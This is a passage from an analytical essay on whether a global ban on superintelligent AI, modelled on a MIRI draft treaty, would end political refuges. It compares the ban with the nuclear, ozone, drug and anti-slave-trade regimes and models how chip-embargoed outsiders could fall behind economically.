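No state in the table serves every function well, but together they might serve all four. A journalist could live in the chipless state, read about experiments in the closed one, and benefit from the limits the nuclear holdout placed on the coalition's ambitions. Losing a single state could therefore matter a great deal. If the nuclear holdout joined the coalition, the journalist would be just as welcome in the chipless state but less protected there.

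There might also be no single moment when refuge disappears. The last place to train a forbidden model could close decades before the last place to hide from the police. If the coalition had gained the ability to stop the closed state's work but had not decided to use it, the state might look untouched long after it had stopped being a refuge, because its citizens would be relying on the coalition's restraint.

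### One rule everywhere and one ruler everywhere

A rule can apply in every country without a world government. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it would have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government is one example. A superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten would also qualify, and so might a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another, if it was detailed enough to coordinate the whole of society.

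Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve problems that rival states cannot, such as arms races, but worries that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Separate states have some protection against this. A badly run country may lose out to competitors or be invaded. Its people may emigrate, technology may reach it from abroad, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom argues that none of these protections would exist under a bad singleton. These protections overlap closely with the functions of a refuge, since emigrants need shelter, reformers need another society to compare with their own, and an invasion requires an outside power.

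The MIRI coalition would not be a singleton on this definition. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto a decision. The council's members would fund it through contributions, and it could not levy taxes. Article XII forbids members to use Protective Actions as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory. The coalition would therefore impose a common rule on AI while leaving at least two governments in power. A person in trouble with Washington could still look to Beijing for help, except on AI, where the two governments would be on the same side.

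Taxation offers a more ordinary example of how one rule could apply everywhere without a world government. Somin discusses a plan by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for a 15 percent minimum tax on multinational firms, which 140 governments have endorsed. If every country applied it, a company could no longer move to escape the tax. Somin thinks this would be bad for the world, but a dissident could still flee a dictator by going to a neighboring country.

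One ruler could also allow many different rules. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies to reduce the risk of a general failure. People could move between these societies and learn from their results. None would be a refuge, though, because the singleton could abolish them.

A global AI regime could gradually become a world government. Somin warns that strong global governance can turn into a world state in all but name, and that people might be slower to notice the danger because it lacks the name. AI rules seem especially prone to this because their subject keeps growing. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say it needs refining so that it clearly excludes things like spellcheck. Even with a better definition, a body that controlled AI would control more of the economy as more industries came to depend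 on AI, without any change to the treaty. That way, it could gain Bostrom's second power, control over the major features of its domain.

### Would the AI rule end every refuge?

Some opponents of an AI ban think the danger would come from enforcing it. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. One way to fill in the argument is that the ban fails if even one state escapes it, so the regime must be able to reach every state. A refuge is by definition outside the regime's reach, so a regime that could enforce the ban would leave no refuge.

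But "reach" means two different things in this argument. The regime needs to find and stop large AI projects in every country to enforce the ban, but it would also need to seize fugitives, silence newspapers and overturn ordinary laws in every country to end all refuge. The chipless state is within reach only in the narrower sense. On this view, the regime ends refuge only for large AI projects. Even some AI research would still be allowed, since Article VIII does not restrict work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

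A missile able to destroy a data centre could just as easily destroy a parliament, but the strongest military powers can already do both in most countries without a treaty. The regime would give them much better information about other countries' computers, and a promise that fellow members would not obstruct reasonable measures against ASI. That promise would not cover an attack on a parliament to punish it for sheltering a journalist. The objection therefore seems right about the regime's early years, at least if members keep to the treaty's text.

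This argument is less convincing over several decades. Chips that can train a forbidden model can also run the AI that businesses and armies use every day, so withholding them would deny outsiders both. A state without these chips might grow more slowly, and if it keeps falling behind, it may eventually be unable to shelter anyone the coalition is pursuing. The ban would then have weakened every kind of refuge, even though it formally forbids only one activity.

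### How an outsider could fall behind

Suppose two economies start out the same size. One belongs to the coalition and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other goes without advanced AI and grows by 3 percent. These rates are invented. After 20 years the coalition economy would be 6.7 times its original size and the outsider 1.8 times, so the ratio between them would be

(1.10 ÷ 1.03)²⁰ ≈ 3.7.

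After 40 years the coalition's economy would be almost 14 times the size of the outsider's, even though the two started out equal and the outsider grew richer every year. Scher and colleagues expect that the ban might have to last for decades, so both periods are reasonable.

The illustration assumes that both growth rates stay constant, that being denied AI accounts for the whole seven-point difference, and that the outsider can't catch up by trading with the coalition or copying it. It also assumes that the two economies start at the same size, which favors the outsider. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that if both economies grew at the same rate, their relative sizes would never change.

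Published figures suggest a smaller but still serious gap. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated economic growth from 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. If the coalition and the outsider started with economies of equal size and grew at 6.8 and 3 percent a year respectively, the coalition's would be about 2.1 times as large after 20 years. Much smaller differences in growth can matter if they last long enough. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A difference of only 0.7 percentage points a year would widen the gap that much.

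Some evidence suggests that AI is already spreading unevenly. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that use of Anthropic's models rises strongly with national income, and that people in Singapore used them 4.6 times as much as the country's population would predict. If heavy users also gain most in productivity, poor countries could stop catching up with rich ones even without an embargo, and an embargo would add to the gap.

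Yet RAND's scenario allows for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to emerge, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, while the MIRI draft is meant to stop development before AGI can automate AI research. Members would face the same training limits as everyone else. Their advantage would come from running more copies of today's models on more chips. Outsiders could still use some of those models, because companies have published many of them for anyone to download, and Scher and colleagues think it would be infeasible to stop people from using them. Renting computing power would also help outsiders, for as long as the coalition allowed it.

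In theory, outsiders' prospects are a little better. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes an argument that "meek" models, which developers train on a constant budget, could close much of the gap with models whose budgets grow exponentially. Some measures of performance have a ceiling, so the more expensive model has little room to improve once it gets close, while the cheaper one keeps gaining. But the cheaper model gains because the same money buys more effective computing power each year. A chip embargo combined with a ban on research into better training methods would prevent much of that increase.

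Forethought's analysis is more worrying for outsiders. It considers what might happen after AGI, when an economy could turn its output directly into more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. A simple model of this is

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's size at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate in this model is proportional to the size of the economy, so a bloc with three quarters of world output would at first grow three times as fast as the remaining quarter, and the difference would then increase. Forethought reckons that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. A coalition that also included China would have a larger share still.

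Forethought's main reason for doubt is that countries outside the bloc would copy the bloc's technology, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The leading countries could probably prevent this only with a large, coordinated effort, which Forethought thinks would most likely be an extension of the current export controls on AI chips. MIRI's coalition would from the start have much of what such an effort requires, even though its purpose would be to prevent ASI.

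The ban would also hold back this kind of growth for members, but perhaps not forever. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be creating a globally monitored AI development project. If the coalition started such a project while still denying chips to non-members, it could have AGI while non-members had only old hardware and old models. An outsider that had managed reasonably well during the ban might then fall too far behind to catch up within a few years.

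Countervailing power would probably weaken most from such a decline, because it depends on relative strength. A nuclear arsenal can deter a much richer enemy, so the nuclear holdout might last longer than the others. Even that isn't certain, since Scher and colleagues say one risk of advanced AI is that it could undermine strategic deterrence. Sheltering a fugitive would take few resources, but the coalition could offer more and more for the fugitive's return, and a poor government would find the offer harder to refuse.

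Comparisons with a country outside the regime could also mislead people in member states. They might see that the country was poor and conclude that the regime's rules were good for growth, when the embargo had done much to make it poor.

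## Four past regimes that enforced rules on outsiders

Governments have tried before to enforce worldwide rules on states that never accepted them, covering nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, drugs and the slave trade. The four regimes differed in how they treated outsiders, which functions of a refuge survived, and how well the regimes' mistakes were corrected.

### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty has 191 member states, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

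North Korea is harder to classify. It joined the treaty in 1985 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving. The DPRK government's *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea* (2003) blamed a "vicious hostile policy". Article X of the treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea had given notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect, so in 2003 it argued that it had only one more day to wait. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, calls the withdrawal illegal because North Korea did not give proper notice. A list by the Acronym Institute (2004) still included North Korea as a member. Most governments now treat it as outside the treaty, though DW notes that some UN documents leave its formal status uncertain.

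The restrictions on nuclear exports to India are the closest precedent for a chip embargo. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In 1992, according to Disarmament Diplomacy, the group made most nuclear trade conditional on inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear sites, exempting the five recognised nuclear powers. India refused to open its military sites and so lost access to the world nuclear market.

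The suppliers relented in September 2008, after heavy American lobbying. Under the terms set out in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734* (2008), India would separate its civilian sites from its military ones and open the civilian sites to IAEA inspection. It would also keep its moratorium on nuclear tests, control its exports, and not pass enrichment technology to states that lacked it. In return, suppliers could sell to the inspected sites, even though India kept its bombs and stayed outside the treaty.

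The deal gave India special treatment that nobody planned to extend to Pakistan or Israel. Warburg writes in the Nonproliferation Review that Iranian negotiators cited this treatment when they resisted UN sanctions, and that some non-aligned states called the deal a double standard.

North Korea received much harsher treatment. After its nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009, the Security Council imposed sanctions under Chapter VII, as recounted in the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). More tests and sanctions followed. The country became poorer and more isolated but did not disarm. According to the South China Morning Post's *North Korea says nuclear status will not change despite external pressure*, it has now tested six times and probably has dozens of warheads.

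Iran has suffered the most force, though it has belonged to the treaty since ratifying it in 1970. On 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection duties. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the inspectors, but its foreign minister said on 3 July that the country remained committed to the treaty (The Irish Times, *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister*, 2025). UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal returned later in 2025.

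Iran was still a member on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began a much larger war. Middle East Eye's *Are US-Israeli strikes on Iran legal under international law?* notes that the Security Council had not authorised the strikes. A month later, Flatoff reports, an Iranian legislator introduced a bill to leave the treaty. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China opposed the vote and can veto any measure. Iran's parliament was still debating withdrawal in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament could pass the law quickly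 once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета.

Iran has a legal right to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the required three months' notice would give Israel and the United States time to respond. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that other governments would almost certainly read a withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb, which could raise the risk of further attack. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst, added that Iran gains more by staying in and limiting inspections, since this keeps its enemies uncertain.

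The five cases suggest what drew coercion and what did not.

| State | Treaty status | Nuclear weapons when pressure peaked? | Heaviest pressure over its programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Yes | Trade ban, waived in 2008; American sanctions after its 1998 tests |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Yes | Trade ban; American sanctions, mostly lifted in 2001 |
| Israel | Never joined | Yes, by most accounts | Trade ban |
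| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 | Yes | UN sanctions |
| Iran | Member since 1970 | No | UN sanctions, strikes and war |

Who suffered most depended more on whether a state could hurt an attacker badly than on whether it had joined the treaty. Israel, which never joined, has bombed nuclear sites in three states that did: Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran. North Korea is far poorer than Iran, but it has nuclear weapons, and its artillery could devastate Seoul. Support from a powerful state also helped. The United States protected Israel and wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China.

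A rival explanation is that states were coerced for breaking promises. Iran and North Korea had signed the treaty and then violated their inspection duties, whereas India had made no such promise. This fits the UN sanctions fairly well, since the Security Council condemned India and Pakistan for testing weapons in 1998 but did not sanction them. But it does not explain why the attackers struck Iran, which had not built a bomb, and not North Korea. The war of 2026 also had aims beyond the nuclear programme, including regime change, so it was not simply enforcement. Five cases are too few to settle the question, but the use of force seems to depend most on whether a state is weak and lacks protectors.

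The nuclear regime did not interfere with most functions of a refuge. For example, it never tried to stop India from sheltering exiles or running its own economy. Four countries developed nuclear weapons despite the ban, and each gained some countervailing power from them.

The nuclear inspection system has a mixed record on mistakes. Before 1991, inspectors mostly checked the sites that governments declared, and they missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. The IAEA's members made the correction themselves, but only after the Gulf War exposed the programme. In 1997 they agreed on a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

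The division between five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else has proved much harder to revise. Amending the treaty requires the consent of all five, and its members have never amended it. The suppliers' deal with India went around the rule without changing it. People still dispute whether the deal corrected a mistake or rewarded a holdout, but India got it because it was large enough for the suppliers to want its business and friendship, and a smaller country such as Peru would probably have waited much longer.

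Mistaken uses of force were worse, because nobody could reverse them. In March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, largely over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. The June 2025 strikes on Iran also left inspectors knowing less. Iran has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade, and DW reports that inspectors have been unable to verify where much of it is since the strikes. An AI coalition that bombed a data centre on "credible evidence", as the MIRI draft allows, could make the same kind of error and then lose track of the surviving chips and researchers.

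The tolerance shown to nuclear holdouts would not carry over. Scher and colleagues contrast the NPT, which contains an existing threat, with their draft, which is meant to prevent one from arising. The world has lived with four nuclear outsiders for decades, but on MIRI's premise it could not live with even one that built ASI. The favouritism could easily carry over, however, and rules that bound only weak states could look universal to Peru long before they applied to every state.

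### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The first targets included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Its negotiators worried that factories would move to countries outside the treaty and sell CFCs back to members, so Article 4 restricts trade with non-members.

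Under the current wording of the treaty's *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members had to stop importing the first group of chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The article also provides for bans on products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members must discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not offer new subsidies for equipment that would help non-members produce them. Technology for recycling the chemicals or developing substitutes is exempt from those last two limits. Threats of this kind were part of the plan from the beginning, since the original text, also in UNEP's *Article 4*, required an import ban within a year of the treaty taking effect.

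This is coercion by the baseline used for chips, because the treaty stopped companies from trading with outsiders when both sides were willing, partly to make the outsiders change their behaviour. The coercion is mild, though, and the treaty includes an unusually generous exemption that lets outsiders keep their markets by obeying the rules without joining. Paragraph 8 allows normal trade with a non-member if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted the data to show it.

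Members have used this exception many times. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* appears in a list of decisions that applied the exception to Colombia and later to states including Belgium, Poland, Kenya and Haiti. The list includes European states because paragraph 9 defines outsiders separately for each chemical. A state that has joined the Protocol but not accepted a later amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals that amendment controls, so Belgium could be a member for one refrigerant but not for another.

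The MIRI draft is stricter because its embargo depends on membership. An outsider could obey every training limit and still get no chips, unless it had a special arrangement like the one suggested for Taiwan. The ozone treaty's exception is an alternative, because it depends on an outsider's conduct and leaves it free to choose whether to join.

By 2009 every UN member had ratified the Protocol. Trade pressure was only part of the reason. China and India held out at first and joined after rich countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer members pay for the change. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell. No state remained outside the Protocol as a refuge for making CFCs, but states kept control over everything else, so a country like Sweden could still protect exiles as well as before.

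The regime then discovered a serious problem of its own making. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the banned chemicals, do almost no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, once standard in car air conditioners, warms the planet about as much as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If half a kilogram leaks from one car, the effect is

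0.5 × 1,430 ≈ 715 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

Billions of people buying air conditioning would have cancelled part of the gain from phasing out CFCs, which also warm the climate.

Members corrected this without any outsider forcing them to. In 2009 Micronesia, a Pacific country of about 100,000 people, joined Mauritius in proposing that the ozone treaty control HFCs. The United States, Canada and Mexico soon made a similar proposal. India and several Gulf states resisted for years, partly because hot countries needed affordable cooling. In October 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which schedules HFC cuts of 80 percent or more by the late 2040s, with later deadlines for poorer countries. The consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) now has a separate article, 2J, for HFCs.

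The correction brought some new coercion. Members that don't ratify the Kigali Amendment will count as outsiders for HFCs, and the trade bans on them begin in 2033. Although every state had joined the treaty, the amendment created a new group of non-members. It gave them more than sixteen years to decide whether to ratify.

The Kigali case is the best counterexample to the claim that a regime without outsiders cannot correct itself. It shows that correction is possible, but not that it is likely for AI, since the ozone regime had several advantages. Scientists could measure HFCs in the atmosphere from anywhere and calculate their effects in a laboratory. The treaty's institutions already had experience running phase-outs, and makers of newer refrigerants stood to profit from another one.

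The ozone regime has also relaxed its rules when they were too strict. Members allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the general ban in rich countries, until patients had alternatives. Doctors could identify the people who would suffer without the inhalers. An AI ban that prevented a new medicine would also have victims, but they would go unnoticed because no one would know that the medicine had been possible.

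Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol also left states some freedom. Members may leave with a year's notice, and the treaty has no army to stop them. The 198 parties have their own governments, scientists, newspapers and votes, and a country as small as Micronesia could put HFCs on the agenda. An AI regime might copy these features. The MIRI draft instead has a two-member council, under which Micronesia would have little chance of changing a bad rule that Washington and Beijing supported.

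### Drugs

The 1961 *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* limits drugs such as heroin, cocaine and cannabis to medical and scientific use. It reaches outsiders through the legal trade in medicines. The International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of experts, collects estimates of how much of each drug every country needs for the year. It asks non-members for figures too, and makes its own estimate for any country that sends none. Article 31 forbids members to export more of a drug to a country than that country's estimate.

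A country outside the drug treaty that wants morphine for its hospitals has no legal duty to file any papers, but the main exporters are members and may not sell it more than the Board has allowed. Under Article 14, if any country, member or not, seriously endangers the treaty's aims, the Board can ask it for an explanation and eventually recommend that members stop trading drugs with it. This arrangement resembles the embargo in the MIRI draft, except that the drug treaty lets outsiders buy what they need for approved uses.

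Nearly every state has now joined, so the pressure for change has come mainly from unhappy members. Bolivia is the clearest example. People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves for thousands of years, for energy and to relieve altitude sickness, and the leaf is also the raw material for cocaine. The Convention put the leaf under the same controls as cocaine and required members to abolish coca chewing within 25 years. These rules were based largely on the findings of a UN commission that had visited Peru and Bolivia in 1949 and treated chewing as a harmful habit.

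Bolivia joined the Convention in 1976, and in 2009 adopted a constitution that protects coca as part of the country's heritage. That year it also asked to delete the treaty's rule against chewing coca, but the United States and more than a dozen other countries blocked the change by objecting. Bolivia gave notice in 2011 and left at the start of 2012. It immediately applied to rejoin with a reservation, a formal exception for itself, that allowed chewing and other traditional uses.

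The rules let members block such a reservation if a third of them objected, which meant about sixty states. Only fifteen did, and Bolivia returned in early 2013 with its exception. Blocking a reservation took many more states than blocking an amendment, so Bolivia was able to get by leaving for a year what it had failed to get by asking for an amendment. A right of exit can therefore be useful even to a state that wants to stay.

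But the correction was partial, because Bolivia's exception left the coca leaf on the treaty's list for every other country, including Peru. From 2008, the US president also listed Bolivia year after year as failing in its duties on drug control.

Cannabis laws changed through open disobedience of the drug treaties. Voters in Colorado and Washington legalised recreational cannabis in 2012, Uruguay did so nationally in 2013 and Canada followed in 2018. Canada's foreign minister admitted that legalisation would break some of the country's treaty obligations. The International Narcotics Control Board protested, but no one imposed an embargo on Canada. Researchers could then compare addiction, arrests and road accidents in places with different laws, which had been difficult when nearly every government banned the drug.

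In December 2020, the UN's drugs commission voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the treaty's list of especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. The vote left recreational use forbidden. People still disagree about whether prohibition was a mistake, but the defectors made it possible to study the alternative, and a majority of the commission then accepted that cannabis had medical uses. Even so, the change came nearly sixty years after the treaty was signed.

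Another mistake has lasted even longer. The treaty is supposed to guarantee morphine for pain, yet the Board itself has repeatedly reported that patients in much of the world get too little of it. This is partly due to poverty, a shortage of trained doctors, and national rules that make doctors afraid to prescribe it. Defection tends to fix errors that annoy a government or a large group of voters, but few patients dying in pain can organise a campaign, and no government has an interest in leaving the treaty over them.

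An AI regime could allow some correction of this kind. If a member thought the training limits on medical models were too strict, it could leave, train one under inspection and let others see the result. Under the MIRI draft, however, this experiment could lead to sabotage or a military strike. If any unauthorised project could end in disaster, the coalition could hardly wait sixty years to see what happened to the states that left. Embargoes are also more effective against AI than against cannabis, because Canadians could grow cannabis from a handful of seeds, but a country can't easily make its own H100 chips.

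### The slave trade

Losing a refuge was at least potentially harmful in all three earlier cases, but Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade shows that some refuges should be closed.

Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then pressed other states to do the same. Brazil agreed by treaty in 1826 to end its trade within three years of ratification and to treat later offenders as pirates. In 1831 it passed a law against the trade, but its officials barely enforced it. Britain also had a treaty right to search suspected Brazilian slave ships, and courts with judges from both countries ruled on the ships it seized. That agreement expired in March 1845, and Brazil declined to renew it.

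Parliament responded in August with the Aberdeen Act, which let the Royal Navy seize Brazilian slave ships and bring them before British courts. Brazil had promised to stop the trade but had not agreed to let Britain alone police and judge its ships. It protested that the Act violated its sovereignty. In 1850 British warships went further and attacked slave ships inside Brazilian ports.

At first the Act seemed to fail. Slave traders landed more people in the late 1840s than before, over 50,000 in some years, while a cut in British sugar duties raised demand for slave-grown sugar. After the attacks of 1850, Brazil passed a new law and enforced it. Arrivals dropped to a few thousand in 1851 and almost stopped soon after. Historians disagree about how much Britain caused this, because yellow fever, fear of slave revolts and planters' debts to the traders had also weakened support for the trade.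 The naval attacks probably at least determined the timing.

The slave trade lost one of its last large refuges in Brazil, and hundreds of thousands of people may have escaped being shipped there as a result. Brazil could still serve as a refuge in other ways, because it kept its government, its foreign policy and its right to admit exiles. Unfortunately, it also kept slavery itself until 1888.

Britain enforced its ban selectively, and was much more patient with the United States than with Brazil, which had a weaker navy. The United States refused to let the Royal Navy search its ships, and slave traders took to flying the American flag. Britain had plenty of reason to board those ships, but it did not pass a law like the Aberdeen Act against the United States. It waited until 1862, when Washington agreed to mutual searches during the Civil War.

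The campaign also harmed people it was meant to help. Courts in Rio de Janeiro freed Africans from captured ships and then placed them in compulsory apprenticeships, often for fourteen years and in conditions close to slavery. Brazil did not free the last of them until 1864. British politicians did have to defend the wider policy in public. In March 1850, the House of Commons rejected, by 232 votes to 154, a motion to end the use of force against the slave trade, after the prime minister had staked his government on the result.

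The case shows that a refuge's value depends partly on what people do there and to whom. If building ASI anywhere would endanger everyone, a country that let companies build it would be more like a port for slave ships than a home for dissidents, and closing that refuge would benefit even most of the people who lived there. But the evidence that ASI is dangerous is much weaker than the evidence against the slave trade was. By 1845, thousands of survivors, sailors and naval officers could describe what happened on slave ships. The danger from ASI is a forecast, and people who have studied it closely still disagree about how likely it is.

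A ban on ASI would also have no natural end, unlike the campaign against the Brazilian slave trade. Parliament repealed the Aberdeen Act in 1869, when that trade had been over for more than a decade and nobody expected it to revive. Under an ASI ban, people would still know how to train large models, and the computation needed would keep falling.

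## How places outside a regime expose and correct its mistakes

Many of the officials who kept the drug treaty's ban on coca chewing probably thought they were protecting people's health. If the ban was wrong, it was a mistake, meaning a bad rule that people keep in good faith and would change if they saw the evidence. A regime is captured, by contrast, when a faction controls it for its own ends. That faction may already know that a rule does harm, and more evidence won't persuade it to change the rule.

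Self-interest and sincere belief can become hard to tell apart. If an AI treaty let a handful of licensed companies run all the large models, those companies would profit from limits that kept out competitors. Thirty years later, their directors might sincerely believe the limits were necessary. Evidence is still useful as long as the people in charge would act on it, and one argument for leaving some states outside a regime is that they can provide that evidence.

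### Four kinds of mistake

An AI regime could be too strict. Peru might want to train a medical model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in the MIRI draft, and the model might be harmless and save many lives.

The regime could also be too lax. As training became more efficient, a limit that was safe when the regime began could permit something dangerous ten years later.

Third, the limit may apply to the wrong quantity. Training compute is easy to count, but developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running thousands of copies. A limit on training alone would not cover this, though the draft's monitoring of large chip clusters would detect some of it.

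Finally, the regime could forbid research that would have made AI easier to control. Article VIII of the draft restricts work on training methods, and officials would have to guess which projects would help before anyone had done them.

| Mistake | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Too strict | A state outside trains larger models for years without serious harm |
| Too lax | A permitted model causes an accident, or a stricter state gives up very little |
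| Wrong quantity | Someone builds a dangerous system while staying under the limit |
| Wrong research forbidden | Researchers elsewhere do the work and make AI safer |

Places outside the regime matter most when its rules are too strict or forbid the wrong research, because members who obey such rules never see what the forbidden research would have produced. Members can learn that a rule is too lax from their own accidents, provided that the first one is small enough to survive.

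### The argument from comparison

The argument is that some states outside the regime try what it forbids, because they disagree with the rule or hope to profit. People in member states find out what happened, compare it with their own experience, and press their governments to change the rule if the outsiders seem better off.

Galileo's case shows how places outside a regime can correct its mistakes, and how long that can take. In 1633 the Roman Inquisition made him renounce the view that the Earth moves and banned the book that defended it. His next book, on mechanics, came out five years later in Leiden, in the Dutch Republic, where the Inquisition had no power. Astronomers in Protestant countries could openly build on the idea of a moving Earth, and it worked so well that Catholic astronomers came to use it too. The Church removed Galileo's book from its list of banned books in 1835,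 about two hundred years after the trial.

The chip embargo would keep most outsiders from trying to build the large models the regime forbids. The few states that managed it might be unusually reckless. If one of their projects went badly, members could not easily tell whether large models were dangerous or whether that government had been careless.

A successful project outside the regime might stay secret. Under the MIRI draft, a government that announced a forbidden training run would risk sabotage or a missile strike, so it would have good reason to hide the results. Foreign spies might learn of them, but spy agencies rarely publish what they find. The MIRI team's proposed ban on importing outsiders' AI services would also stop people in member states from trying the products. Some results would get out anyway. A cure for a common cancer, for example, would be hard to hide because patients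 would travel to get it.

Members would then have to believe what they heard. They might suspect the outsider of faking its results, and even honest results could leave them unsure, because a disaster that hasn't happened yet may still be coming. Suppose that a forbidden project carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of ten quiet years is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A member who initially thought "no risk" and "1 percent a year" equally likely should, after those ten years, put the chance of "no risk" at only about 53 percent. The outsider's good record would be some evidence about a small yearly risk, but very weak evidence. Evidence of benefits would build up much faster, since people can see whether a medicine works.

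Even if voters were convinced that a rule was mistaken, they might not get it changed, since under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could veto the change. Members might also rush to loosen their limits out of fear if an outsider trained a powerful military model, even if those limits were right. Governments that compare themselves with a rival have a reason to copy whatever makes it strong, which may not be good or safe.

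### One court in China, many in Europe

Historians have argued for centuries over whether rival states correct errors better than a single empire does. In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, Gibbon counted twelve powerful kingdoms and many smaller states in the Europe of his day. Under Rome, he wrote, the happiness of a hundred million people had depended on one or two men, who might even be children. In a divided Europe, he argued, a fool might rule one country while a genius ruled another, and competition between countries sped up the progress of knowledge and industry.

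The favourite example today compares China's Ming voyages with those of Columbus. Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors sent seven large fleets into the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa, and then stopped. The magazine The Market for Ideas, following the American writer Jared Diamond's account, says that the court eunuchs who backed the voyages lost influence to factions that did not want to pay for them. An admiral who disagreed had no other Chinese emperor to ask, whereas Columbus could ask many rulers. The king of Portugal turned him down, but by Diamond's count, quoted in Cabello's *Divided into progress!*, he found a sponsor among Europe's hundreds of princes on the fifth try.

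The example shows that division gives an idea more chances, but it is a poor example of correcting a mistake. The Portuguese king's advisers were right to doubt Columbus, who thought Asia was about a quarter as far away as it is. His crews would have starved if America had not been in the way. Spain's gamble then brought conquest and disease to millions of people who had no say in it. The Ming court had sensible reasons to save money, including a dangerous enemy on its northern border. Its long restrictions on private sea trade look more like a real error. Smuggling and piracy grew until the court partly lifted the ban in 1567, so a unified empire could also correct itself, though slowly and after much violence.

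The economic historians Eric Jones and Joel Mokyr make more careful versions of the argument that don't depend on Columbus. Jones described Europe's system of states as a kind of insurance against stagnation, since no ruler could stop progress everywhere at once. Mokyr adds that thinkers in trouble at home could move, while letters and printed books kept them in touch with readers across the continent. On his account, Europe needed both its many governments and something close to a single market for ideas. A state outside the AI regime would provide only the first if it were cut off from scientific exchange.

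Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome*, calls Europe's failure to rebuild an empire on Rome's scale the most important precondition for modern economic growth. Rome once ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people, and no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. Scheidel examines seven occasions, from the sixth century to Napoleon, when someone might have rebuilt such an empire, and concludes that none was likely to succeed. According to a passage reproduced in Heller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, division produced variety and competition, while the stability of the state system preserved what worked.

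*The Great Escape* (Turchin, 2020), a largely favourable review of Scheidel's book, describes two ways competition changed states. Governments copied successful rivals, most visibly in guns, drill and fortifications. States that failed to adapt could disappear, as Poland-Lithuania did when its neighbours divided it up in the eighteenth century. Only the copying resembles a regime learning from its mistakes, because partition removed a badly organised state but hardly benefited the Poles.

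### What division cost, and what it protected

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, put both sides of the bargain into a model. They treat a continent as a line one unit long, with enemies beyond one or both ends. A ruler who invests M in an army has a strength of

M − βt²

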